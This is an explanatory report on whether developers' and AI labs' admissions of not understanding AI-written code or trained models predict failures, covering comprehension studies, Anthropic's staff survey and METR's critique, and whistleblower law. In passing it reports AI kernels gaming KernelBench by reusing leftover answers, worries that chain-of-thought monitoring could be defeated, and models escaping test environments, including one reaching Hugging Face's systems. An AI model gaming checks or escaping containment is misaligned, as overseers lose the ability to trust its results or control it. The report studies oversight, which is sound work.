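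Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application with their own AI tools, and partway through asked each to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who understood the code had usually written it themselves or told the AI to follow their team's existing conventions. Seniority made less difference. So developers can understand code they did not write if it is built the way they expect.

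### Testing what people say they understand

Most of this testimony has not been checked against an independent measure. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, supplied one in November with an experiment on 35 students, academics and professional developers. The experiment used three small Java tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, calculating grades and calculating invoices. Each participant solved one task alone, solved another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of the third. The researchers assigned tasks to conditions so that the groups had similar experience, and did not tell participants that the study was about understanding.

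They then planted errors in the code and asked each participant to find them. Each participant's own two programs contained four errors apiece, and a ready-made solution to the remaining task contained five. The last column adjusts for differences between people and tasks.

| Code | Planted errors found | Average time spent searching | Time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
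| Produced with the chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

People understood code they had produced with the chatbot less well than code they had written themselves, but far better than a stranger's. They needed an estimated 22% less time per error in their own code than in the chatbot's, though anything from 1% to 38% would fit the data. Part of this difference comes from memory, since participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's.

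The chatbot also cut the average time to write a program from almost 25 minutes to under 15. On programs this small, saving ten minutes of writing looks worth an extra thirty seconds of searching, unless one of the additional errors people missed was serious.

The researchers had also asked people to rate their understanding of each solution from 1 to 5, before anyone knew about the hunt for errors. Each additional point in these elicited ratings predicted about 20% less time per error. This is the most direct evidence so far in any of these fields that people's statements about their own understanding are informative, but it is weak. The data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 1% to 35%, most ratings were 4 or 5, and finding a planted error in a single short routine is very different from preventing an outage.

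The answers also depended on when the researchers asked. At the rating stage, 18 of 33 people gave their own code and the chatbot's code the same score. After the researchers revealed the study's purpose, all of them agreed that they generally understand generated code less well than their own. The later question was about code in general, which may account for the change, but Oertel and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted.

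Ten of Oertel's participants said they had checked the chatbot's code only superficially. "Tests pass, zap, done," said one. "That's a problem for my future self." The chatbot ran on Qwen3-32B, a fairly small downloadable model, and only answered questions in a chat window. Developers in late 2026 often hand a whole task to an AI agent, which leaves them with less to read and decide. Oertel and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by Balepur and colleagues, in which students who built a website with a coding agent could recall and explain much less of their own code than students who used a chatbot. The gap in the table is therefore probably smaller than in current practice.

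### Anthropic's engineers

AI companies' own engineers are among the heaviest users of these tools. In August 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It published the results that December in *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them about 50% more productive. But more than half thought they could hand over at most a fifth of their work to Claude with little or no checking.

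Some feared their deeper skills were fading. One said that when output comes so easily, it is harder to take the time to learn anything. Anthropic described a "paradox of supervision": people need coding skill to check Claude's work, and relying on Claude may weaken that skill. Others said they could now work competently in areas of programming they used to avoid.

Nearly all of the answers concerned the engineers' abilities in general. They did not identify a system at Anthropic that nobody could explain, so no later failure could confirm or refute them. The answers were not anonymous, and employees of a company that sells a coding tool may hesitate to say that it has left them confused. The survey is also dated, because the models of late 2026 do far more of the work unaided.

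### The kernel that nobody could explain

Tangermann (October 2026) reported in *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* that engineers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had scrolled through one of their own kernels without knowing what it did. A kernel here is low-level code that tells a chip how to carry out one step of a calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers.

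Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gave this account in an interview. He said the people showing him the code knew a great deal about the hardware, but "they just have no idea" what this kernel did. If asked about it line by line, he said, they would answer "nope, nope, nope". He added that the AI tests the code itself and produces correct kernels that perform very well, and he did not mean his account as a warning.

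Nanos also helped write SemiAnalysis's report on the visit, *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026). According to the report, SemiAnalysis had gone to see Jalapeño, a chip that OpenAI designed to run AI models. The code was almost certainly a kernel for Jalapeño, although Tangermann calls it a graphics-chip kernel. It handled a step called MLA, which the Chinese company DeepSeek uses in its models to save memory. OpenAI had no MLA kernel of its own until it ran a DeepSeek model for SemiAnalysis's benchmark. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then wrote one without help from the company's kernel engineers.

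The engineers had never needed to understand this code, because nobody at OpenAI had written it, so they had no understanding to lose. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) adds that the DeepSeek model was not part of the original plan for the chip. The company was demonstrating what the chip could do, which made ignorance easy to admit. The admission may even have been useful, since the code's success advertised the AI that wrote it. The public account of the admission comes from a visitor's recollection, and no OpenAI engineer has said the same on the record. Whoever knew the code best may not have been in the room.

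Engineers who cannot explain code may still be able to predict what it will do. OpenAI's team had correctness checks and a tool that looks for certain kinds of faulty behaviour as the code runs. SemiAnalysis confirmed that models running on Jalapeño scored about as well on school mathematics problems as they did on Nvidia's chips. OpenAI says the AI's versions of two other kinds of kernel ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as those its human experts had written. There is no report of the MLA kernel failing, but this is weak evidence so far, because in August 2026 Jalapeño existed only as engineering samples. OpenAI planned to begin using it by the end of the year.

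### Whether failures followed

Tangermann cites the 90-day code-safety programme that Amazon imposed in 2026 as an example of what happens when human oversight fades. Amazon's managers must have been worried, but a company can tighten its rules after a few bad outages whether or not AI-written code caused them. The programme also does not show that anyone had admitted beforehand to not understanding the code that failed. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November Amazon had rewritten its guidelines for software engineers to stress results for customers over how much AI they use. This is a sensible correction if engineers had been using AI to look busy. Amazon was still pursuing fast AI-assisted work, since Bishop also reports that one of its teams had taken a new AI model from idea to public release in under a week.

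*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, published by He and colleagues in July 2026, provides evidence on the other side. They followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, but the share that the company later reverted (undid) did not rise. That share should have risen if developers had lost so much understanding that they were letting through many obvious faults.

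It is better evidence than the Amazon reports because it counts successful changes as well as failed ones. It has two limits as a test of developers' admissions. First, the company made twice as many changes and reverted the same share, so it had to undo about twice as many as before, and customers are affected by the number of faults rather than the percentage. Second, reverts count only faults that somebody notices and can undo. Microsoft's faulty gateway fix, for example, would have counted as a successful change for more than three months.

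Developers mostly predict failures of this slower kind. One writer in the October review says a ten-minute repair becomes "a four-hour forensic investigation" when nobody understands the system. A steady share of reverts is compatible with that, since a team may undo no more changes than before but take far longer to fix the ones it keeps. The quarterly audit another writer proposed would show which files two engineers could not explain. A company could then compare repair times and outages for those files with those for similar files, as Amazon and Microsoft could do with their own components. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

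### Whether tests or proofs can replace understanding

Developers may no longer need to understand their code if something else can guarantee that it works. Nanos made roughly this argument about the kernel, and it is persuasive. Few programmers can explain the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, but they rely on compilers anyway because compilers very rarely go wrong.

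Code can pass a test and still be wrong. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) examines KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks for AI systems that write kernels. One task is to turn each row of a table into proportions that add up to 1. The test used a single table with 393,216 columns, so the correct answers were mostly around 0.0000025, but it accepted any answer within about 0.0001 of the right one, a margin about forty times the size of the answers. A kernel that skipped half of the positions passed, and so did one that shifted every value one place to the right. On another task, a correct textbook method failed because of harmless rounding differences.

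An engineer who understood the task would see at once that the margin was too wide. That requires knowing what the code is for, which is possible even when nobody can follow it line by line. This knowledge matters more with AI systems because they sometimes look for ways to pass a test without doing the work. In KernelBench, some kernels did no calculation and reused the correct answers that the test had left in the chip's memory.

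Martínez and Sorensen of Microsoft Research argue that AI systems should supply a formal proof with each kernel. The proof shows that the code meets a written specification for every permitted input, and a computer program checks each step. They used the programming language Kuiper, whose checker rejects code that might corrupt memory or give the wrong result. AI agents wrote nearly all the code and proofs, and they succeeded on all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. An earlier system, which tried to verify ordinary kernels after they had been written, proved 74% of them free of memory errors but only 14% correct in their results.

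For kernels, then, a proof can serve much of the purpose that an engineer's understanding used to serve. It might even answer Naur's worry about dead programs, because if an AI agent can rewrite a kernel and prove the new version correct, it matters less that no person holds the theory of the old one. But some of the proofs show only that a kernel follows the right formula, and don't establish how large its rounding errors can be.

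A proof also doesn't show whether the specification is right. A proof that MCAS did what its designers had specified would have been valid on both of the 737 MAX flights that crashed. A proof about how Amazon's programs worked together might have exposed the fault that wiped out a database's addresses, but somebody would have had to think of asking for one. Kernels suit this method unusually well because mathematics already defines the right answer. For an accounting system like Horizon, people who understand the business have to decide what the right answer is.

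### Trained models

No one can write such a specification for a chatbot, because there is no formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Engineers choose the data and write the program that trains a model, but the training sets the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Engineers can read all of these numbers and still be unable to explain why the model gave a particular reply.

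Surveys have seldom asked practitioners how well they understand the models they build. The closest large one is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 2,778 responses, from about 15% of those invited. One question was whether users of typical advanced systems in 2028 would be able to "know the true reasons for systems making a particular choice", meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way that humans can understand. Only about 20% of the researchers who answered gave this better than even odds. Their answers were forecasts about users five years ahead, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the researchers understood their own systems. Those who responded to the survey may also have been more concerned than those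 who did not.

*Interpreting Interpretability*, a 2020 study by Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues, suggests that practitioners can also overestimate their understanding. The researchers interviewed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 about tools meant to explain a model's decisions. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. The models were much simpler than today's chatbots. If these data scientists had confidently said they understood a model, that would have been a miss like the one at Three Mile Island, where operators blamed a faulty instrument.

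The best-known admission is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn that AI developers do not understand how their own systems work. He thought they were right to be alarmed, and called this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Perrow might have disagreed, because he found that chemical engineers often knew what worked without knowing why, though they could name the ingredients and the reactions they were aiming for. Amodei wrote the essay to win support for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained models. Anthropic had invested heavily in this research, and he wanted it to be able to detect most problems in a model reliably by 2027.

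Nine months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he reported progress in identifying concepts inside models but did not withdraw the admission. He again compared training a model to growing something rather than building it.

Amodei's admission does not help predict which AI model will fail. He made it about AI models in general, so it applies equally to those that cause serious harm and those that never do, and its likelihood ratio among them is 1. It may still distinguish AI models from other technology. If software that nobody can explain fails more often than software that somebody can, the admission is a reason to take precautions with every AI model.

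A change in what engineers admit could be more informative than an admission they make about every model. In an invented series of 20 models, four later cause a serious incident. Engineers say of all 20 that they cannot explain how the model reaches its answers. For five of them, they add that they are worse at predicting the model's behaviour than they were with the previous one, and three of these five cause an incident. They made the added remark about 75% of the models that failed (three of four) and 12.5% of the others (two of 16), a likelihood ratio of 6. The chance of an incident rises from 20% for any model in the series to 60% for one with the added remark.

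To help predict failure, an admission would have to be about a particular model. Amodei's 2025 essay describes an exercise that could produce such admissions. A team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some of them with the help of interpretability tools. If teams investigated every new model this way, they would be able to explain some odd behaviours but not others. An admission such as "we looked into this for a week and still cannot account for it" would then apply to some models but not others.

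Even then, people's answers could change for reasons unrelated to the model. A new team may know less than the old one, and a team that has just learned to look inside models may discover how much it had been missing, and so report understanding less when it understands more. Engineers might also explain a larger share of each new model's behaviour while the part they cannot explain becomes more dangerous, because the model can do more. A question about understanding would therefore need a separate question about capability, like those Anthropic has also asked its staff.

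## Anthropic's staff survey as evidence in a safety decision

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff whether the model could soon do a junior colleague's job. The question was about the model's ability, so the answers cannot show whether admissions of lost understanding predict failure. They are relevant because Anthropic used them as a main input to a formal risk judgement, which BP never did with the Telos survey at Texas City. An outside reviewer then criticised the survey's design in detail, and most of the objections would also apply to a poll asking engineers whether they still understood a model.

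### The threshold and the saturated tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, ties its precautions to what a model can do. In early 2026 one threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic feared that such a model might speed up AI development until existing safety methods could not keep pace. In its *System Card* (2026), a report released with one of its models, Anthropic stressed that a model would have to handle long projects reliably to meet the threshold, not just do most of a junior researcher's short tasks.

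Anthropic had built automated tests to rule this ability out, reasoning that a model that failed them could not replace a researcher. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. In one test, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to reach a 300-fold speed-up. Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 190-fold with the usual one. On a set of small research projects it scored 0.61, and Anthropic would have ruled the ability out if the score had been below 0.60. Opus 4.6 failed some tests. A compiler it wrote for an unfamiliar programming language passed 66% of the harder checks, short of the required 90%.

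Anthropic called most of these tests saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the results to help rule anything out. A low score would have been reassuring, but a high score on short tasks does not show that a model can do a job over a long period. The company therefore based its decision mainly on the staff survey. It also examined how employees used Opus 4.6 and found many real tasks that the model had failed but that would have been straightforward for a new researcher. Those failures may be better evidence than the survey, but the system card does not give their number.

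The survey had limited practical effect at first. A model over the threshold needed security measures that Anthropic already had, plus a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals. Anthropic had already promised to report on that risk whatever the survey found, and published the report within days. The survey mattered more later that winter, when the company used it to argue that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

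### How five dissenters became none

In the survey, Anthropic asked staff whether the model, with three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools, would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. Eleven people said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic had not set in advance how many "yes" answers would decide the matter, but it expected a model over the threshold to get many, from most parts of the company.

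Earlier surveys focused on the heaviest users of Anthropic's models, whose work may be unusually easy to automate. This time the company deliberately included staff from general research and infrastructure, though it acknowledged that people who have used a model less are less able to judge it.

Several of the five who said "likely" or "already" had given other answers that seemed to contradict this. Some doubted that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help, or said it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or "had more pessimistic views upon reflection". The system card gives both the original answers and the final count of 0 out of 16. Where Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) summarises the result, it states that no participant thought the model met the threshold, but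 does not mention that five had first said otherwise.

In the system card, Anthropic called the case that the model had not crossed the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under its existing protections. But he responded "Yikes" to the reliance on an employee survey and thought that the system for making such decisions had broken down.

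The respondents' written comments were more specific than their votes. They said the model lacked taste, missed consequences that the tests did not cover, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Several thought it had enough "raw power" for the job and sometimes finished a junior researcher's week of work in under a day with some guidance. These comments resemble defect reports because someone could check each one against records of the model's work.

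The closest thing to an admission of lost understanding appears elsewhere in the system card. Anthropic's staff had used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to repair the software that tested the same model. The company warned that as models improve, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". This is a prediction, and Anthropic did not report asking the 16 surveyed staff whether they had already accepted such changes.

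### METR's objections

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, began reviewing the Risk Report's section on automated research in March 2026. Anthropic gave METR the survey's questions and other unpublished material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates a problem as significant if it adds real uncertainty but does not overturn the main conclusion. METR first reviewed the report as it stood, then updated its review to account for corrections it expected Anthropic to make.

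| Problem with the survey or its summary | METR's rating |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer was "under 50%" | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge what AI can do for their work | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant, dropped from the updated review |
| Anthropic questioned only the staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor |
| The title and wording may have encouraged low estimates | Minor |
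| Only 16 people answered | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" | Minor, dropped from the updated review |

The first problem would remain even if every respondent had been honest and perfectly informed. Someone who saw a 2% chance that the model could replace a researcher had to give the same answer as someone who saw a 45% chance. If all sixteen had put the chance at 45%, the result would still have been that none of them believed the model could replace a researcher, yet few people would call a 45% chance very low.

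The missing answer came from one of the five dissenters, who never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". Even if that is true, the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one with no usable answer. The survey covered only modest improvements to the scaffolding, so without the word "modest" the Risk Report seemed to rule out more than the staff had considered. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points, so it removed them from the updated review.

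METR worried that employees might feel more pressure in a follow-up conversation than on a form, but it read summaries of the five exchanges and saw no reason to suspect strong pressure. Even without strong pressure, follow-ups can distort a count if they correct mistakes in only one direction. Some of the 11 who said "unlikely" may have imagined a harder threshold than the real one, and Anthropic describes no similar check on them. On the night before Challenger's launch, managers likewise reopened the one recommendation that would have caused a delay, though under far heavier pressure. Anthropic had a fair reason to ask what people meant, since some of their answers conflicted, but it could also have asked a few of the 11 with little effort.

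The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's next level of precautions, and its opening line described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling that level "out or in", so respondents knew how their answers would be used. METR did not think it improper to tell them this, but another label mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which suggested the expected answer to respondents.

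If the 16 people surveyed had been a random sample, the original five dissenters would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all technical staff holding that view. Even if none of the 16 had dissented, the result would be compatible with about a fifth of staff holding it. A larger poll would measure opinion more precisely, but it would not correct a misconception about the model that everyone at the company shared. That is a good reason to rate the sample size as a minor problem, as METR did.

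METR also objected to the argument built on the survey. It said a model might be dangerous without being able to replace anyone completely, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose its direction. It added that Anthropic had assumed, without arguing for it, that AI research would become automatable before other dangerous fields did.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the Risk Report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication but let it appear without redactions.

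The survey's final answer therefore seems to have been right, but this is weak evidence of how reliable the next one will be. A survey that finds no concern is reassuring only if it has a low miss rate, meaning that staff would have raised concern about a model that really was over the threshold. Anthropic could not check this rate because it had no model known to be over the threshold.

### Whether people can judge what AI does for them

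METR's doubts about staff judgement came partly from its own randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took about 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. METR says it still knows of no other study that has compared people's estimates with experimental results for the same people on the same measure.

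METR ran another trial in late 2025 and thought that AI was probably speeding developers up by then, though it considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. The earlier trial, which found a slowdown, is still relevant because skilled people in it misjudged a tool they had just been using.

This finding supports METR's general scepticism better than it supports a fear that Anthropic's staff understated the danger. The developers in the trial overestimated how useful AI was. If the 16 employees shared that bias, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, and their doubts about it would be more reassuring. But the trial measured time saved, whereas the employees had to imagine what a model could do with tools that nobody had built yet. METR especially doubted that people could judge this for a model they had not used much.

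From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI had affected their work. It asked separately about speed and value because AI can speed up tasks that are hardly worth doing. For example, a researcher might use AI to quickly build an interactive data display that adds little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question.

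METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and adjusted their estimates accordingly, but they may have over-corrected, or their work may differ. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The survey also had a serious selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR e-mailed responded. METR still considers the averages plausible and thinks surveys are worth running, because they are cheap and can cover questions that tests cannot.

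The 16 people at Anthropic estimated how much more productive Opus 4.6 made them. Their answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%, so the highest estimate implies an output multiplier about six times the lowest. Differences in their jobs may explain some of this range, but the 16 may also have understood productivity differently, as METR's respondents did when they separated speed from value.

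### A new threshold and less confidence

Anthropic surveyed staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The model's system card includes a section of survey results and examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's own researchers. The survey of the model's abilities had 18 respondents, according to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a summary of the system card. Anthropic also polled 130 people through the workplace chat service Slack, according to METR's paper on its usage survey.

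The company also changed its threshold. A model would now meet it if it could replace a whole group of research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or speed up AI progress dramatically, for example by doubling its pace. The second condition covers rapid acceleration with people still in charge, a danger METR had said the February argument missed.

Staff testimony is less suited to the new threshold. An engineer knows what a junior colleague does and can judge whether a model could do it, but nobody can tell from their own work whether a whole field is advancing twice as fast. People's estimates of their own productivity are not enough to show this either. Anthropic argued that even a roughly fourfold gain in individual productivity would not double the pace of progress, because extra work brings diminishing returns.

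Measures of output have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of their true gain in productivity, since the number of lines doesn't measure their quality.

By July, Anthropic was using a threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" in the system card for Claude Opus 5. According to SiliconANGLE, the company's August 2026 Risk Report defined the point of concern as twice the pace of progress before AI began speeding it up. SiliconANGLE also reported that Anthropic estimated AI was speeding up its development work but had not yet doubled the pace.

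The August report also covered an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as "less confident in this assessment than we were in prior risk reports". Anthropic was less confident because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Axios took this to mean that Anthropic was struggling to understand what its own models could do and what risks they posed.

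This remark is closer to an admission of lost understanding than anything the 16 employees reported in February. It also concerns a particular model, while Amodei's admission was about AI models in general. But Anthropic had already called its case for Opus 4.6 the most tenuous so far, and in April it was less confident about Mythos Preview than about any earlier model. If the company says this about every new model, the remark will not help readers tell which one to worry about.

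### What METR learned from Anthropic's staff

METR was also running out of tests. In June 2026 it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results (METR, 2026). It judged that the model probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

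As its tests became less useful, METR relied more on what Anthropic told it. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) used scores on 212 benchmarks, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research. For Claude Mythos 5.2, it again used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher, along with a test in which the model had to train a small language model quickly. From these, METR (2026) concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers but probably could not fully automate AI research.

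A single interview replaced the February survey, which METR had faulted for having only 16 respondents. The interview drew on even fewer people, but an interviewer can ask for reasons and examples, and METR could compare the answers with test results. In the survey, Anthropic had asked staff for a verdict and reported that verdict as the finding. The interview still depended on an employee of the company whose model was under review, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's text before the two agreed on the final version.

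With much greater access, METR then examined AI's effect on research inside Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this information was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the omitted evidence in general terms, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

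METR did report that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. These researchers had far more information than the 16 people surveyed in February, yet they were unsure how to interpret the company's own measurements. Their uncertainty would be more useful as a warning if METR had recorded how many of them shared it and which measurements they could not explain.

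In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. If they had, Anthropic's August judgement was wrong, though the company had itself marked it as doubtful.

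## How AI labs could collect warnings and act on them

METR could question Anthropic's researchers because the company agreed. Employees with doubts that nobody has asked about can raise them publicly, with a government body, or through their employer's reporting channel. Since 2024, campaigners, legislators and the companies have expanded these options, mostly for reports of misconduct or catastrophic risk. Few of them are well suited to an engineer who wants to report that her team no longer understands a system.

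### Public warnings since 2024

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted him to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. He risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned if he refused, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He refused anyway, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

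That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risk, and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked them to allow public criticism as long as trade secrets are protected, and not to punish people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. All four signatories still at OpenAI withheld their names, which shows why they thought these protections necessary. The only current employee of either company to sign by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind.

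The letter's signatories complained that companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. That complaint only makes sense if somebody inside knows these things, so the letter was not an admission of lost understanding. A month later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before approaching regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to stop such reports, and published its policy on raising concerns a few months later.

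In July 2025, about 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that developers might lose one of their few ways of following what a model is doing. Many models write out their reasoning in words before answering, and the researchers feared that new training methods could make this text unreadable or misleading. This forecast of lost understanding was unusually testable because it specified which ability developers might lose and how.

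The best-known warning of 2026 was less specific and was mainly a complaint about competitive pressure. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September, writing that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but felt locked in a race.

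Two colleagues who stayed came closer to admitting ignorance. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Like Amodei's admission, these statements cover every model and concern a skill that nobody has ever had, so they cannot help identify which model will fail. Marks also cited models that had already broken out of test environments, so he was not forecasting those incidents. More than 1,300 AI company employees signed a letter that July asking for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, but they did not describe a particular system either.

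General warnings can still have large effects. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites sources who said that Coxon's resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill under negotiation in the Senate. But engineers need an ordinary channel for reporting smaller doubts, because few would resign over one monitoring tool they could not explain, and the public would probably not notice if they did.

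### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the main American law written for this purpose. It protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. According to the text on FindLaw, they may report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with power to act. They need reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but not proof.

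Under *Labor Code section 1107*, as published by Public.Law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that people will struggle to estimate such harm in advance and may keep quiet. Estimating it is especially hard for engineers who cannot predict what their system will do.

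She may have a better route through another part of the law, which lets any employee report a breach of SB 53. Large developers breach it if they make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or don't follow their own published safety framework. If a company claims to have a reliable way to monitor its models, but the people running the monitoring can no longer explain what it catches, their ignorance could be evidence that the claim is misleading. No court appears to have considered this argument.

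SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel. They must send monthly updates to whoever made a report and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. The Institute points out that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under this section if the company punished her. Employees with honest but vague doubts are the most likely to be left unprotected. The law leaves out contractors, who often test models for AI companies. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, although an employee can also sue for damages.

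New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a transparency report when they release such a model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators removed whistleblower protections from the bill before it passed, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains, and accounts differ on whether the 2026 amendments restored any. New York's older employment law matters more here because it already covers contractors and reports of a substantial and specific danger to the public, even if only one person might suffer serious harm.

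In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers who report breaches of EU law. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered the EU's AI Act, according to Koivula and Koch. The relevant article, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies to "the reporting of infringements", so an engineer's admission that they no longer understand a system matters only as a sign that the company has broken a rule. It can be such a sign, because the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it is hard to assess a system that nobody understands. People can report to the European Commission's AI Office, which promises to acknowledge reports within seven working days and normally to give feedback within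 three months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI staff. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide nearly the same protections and extend them to contractors. Congress had passed neither by August. Sayidali and colleagues support the whistleblower bill by citing an OpenAI model that escaped a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned the government.

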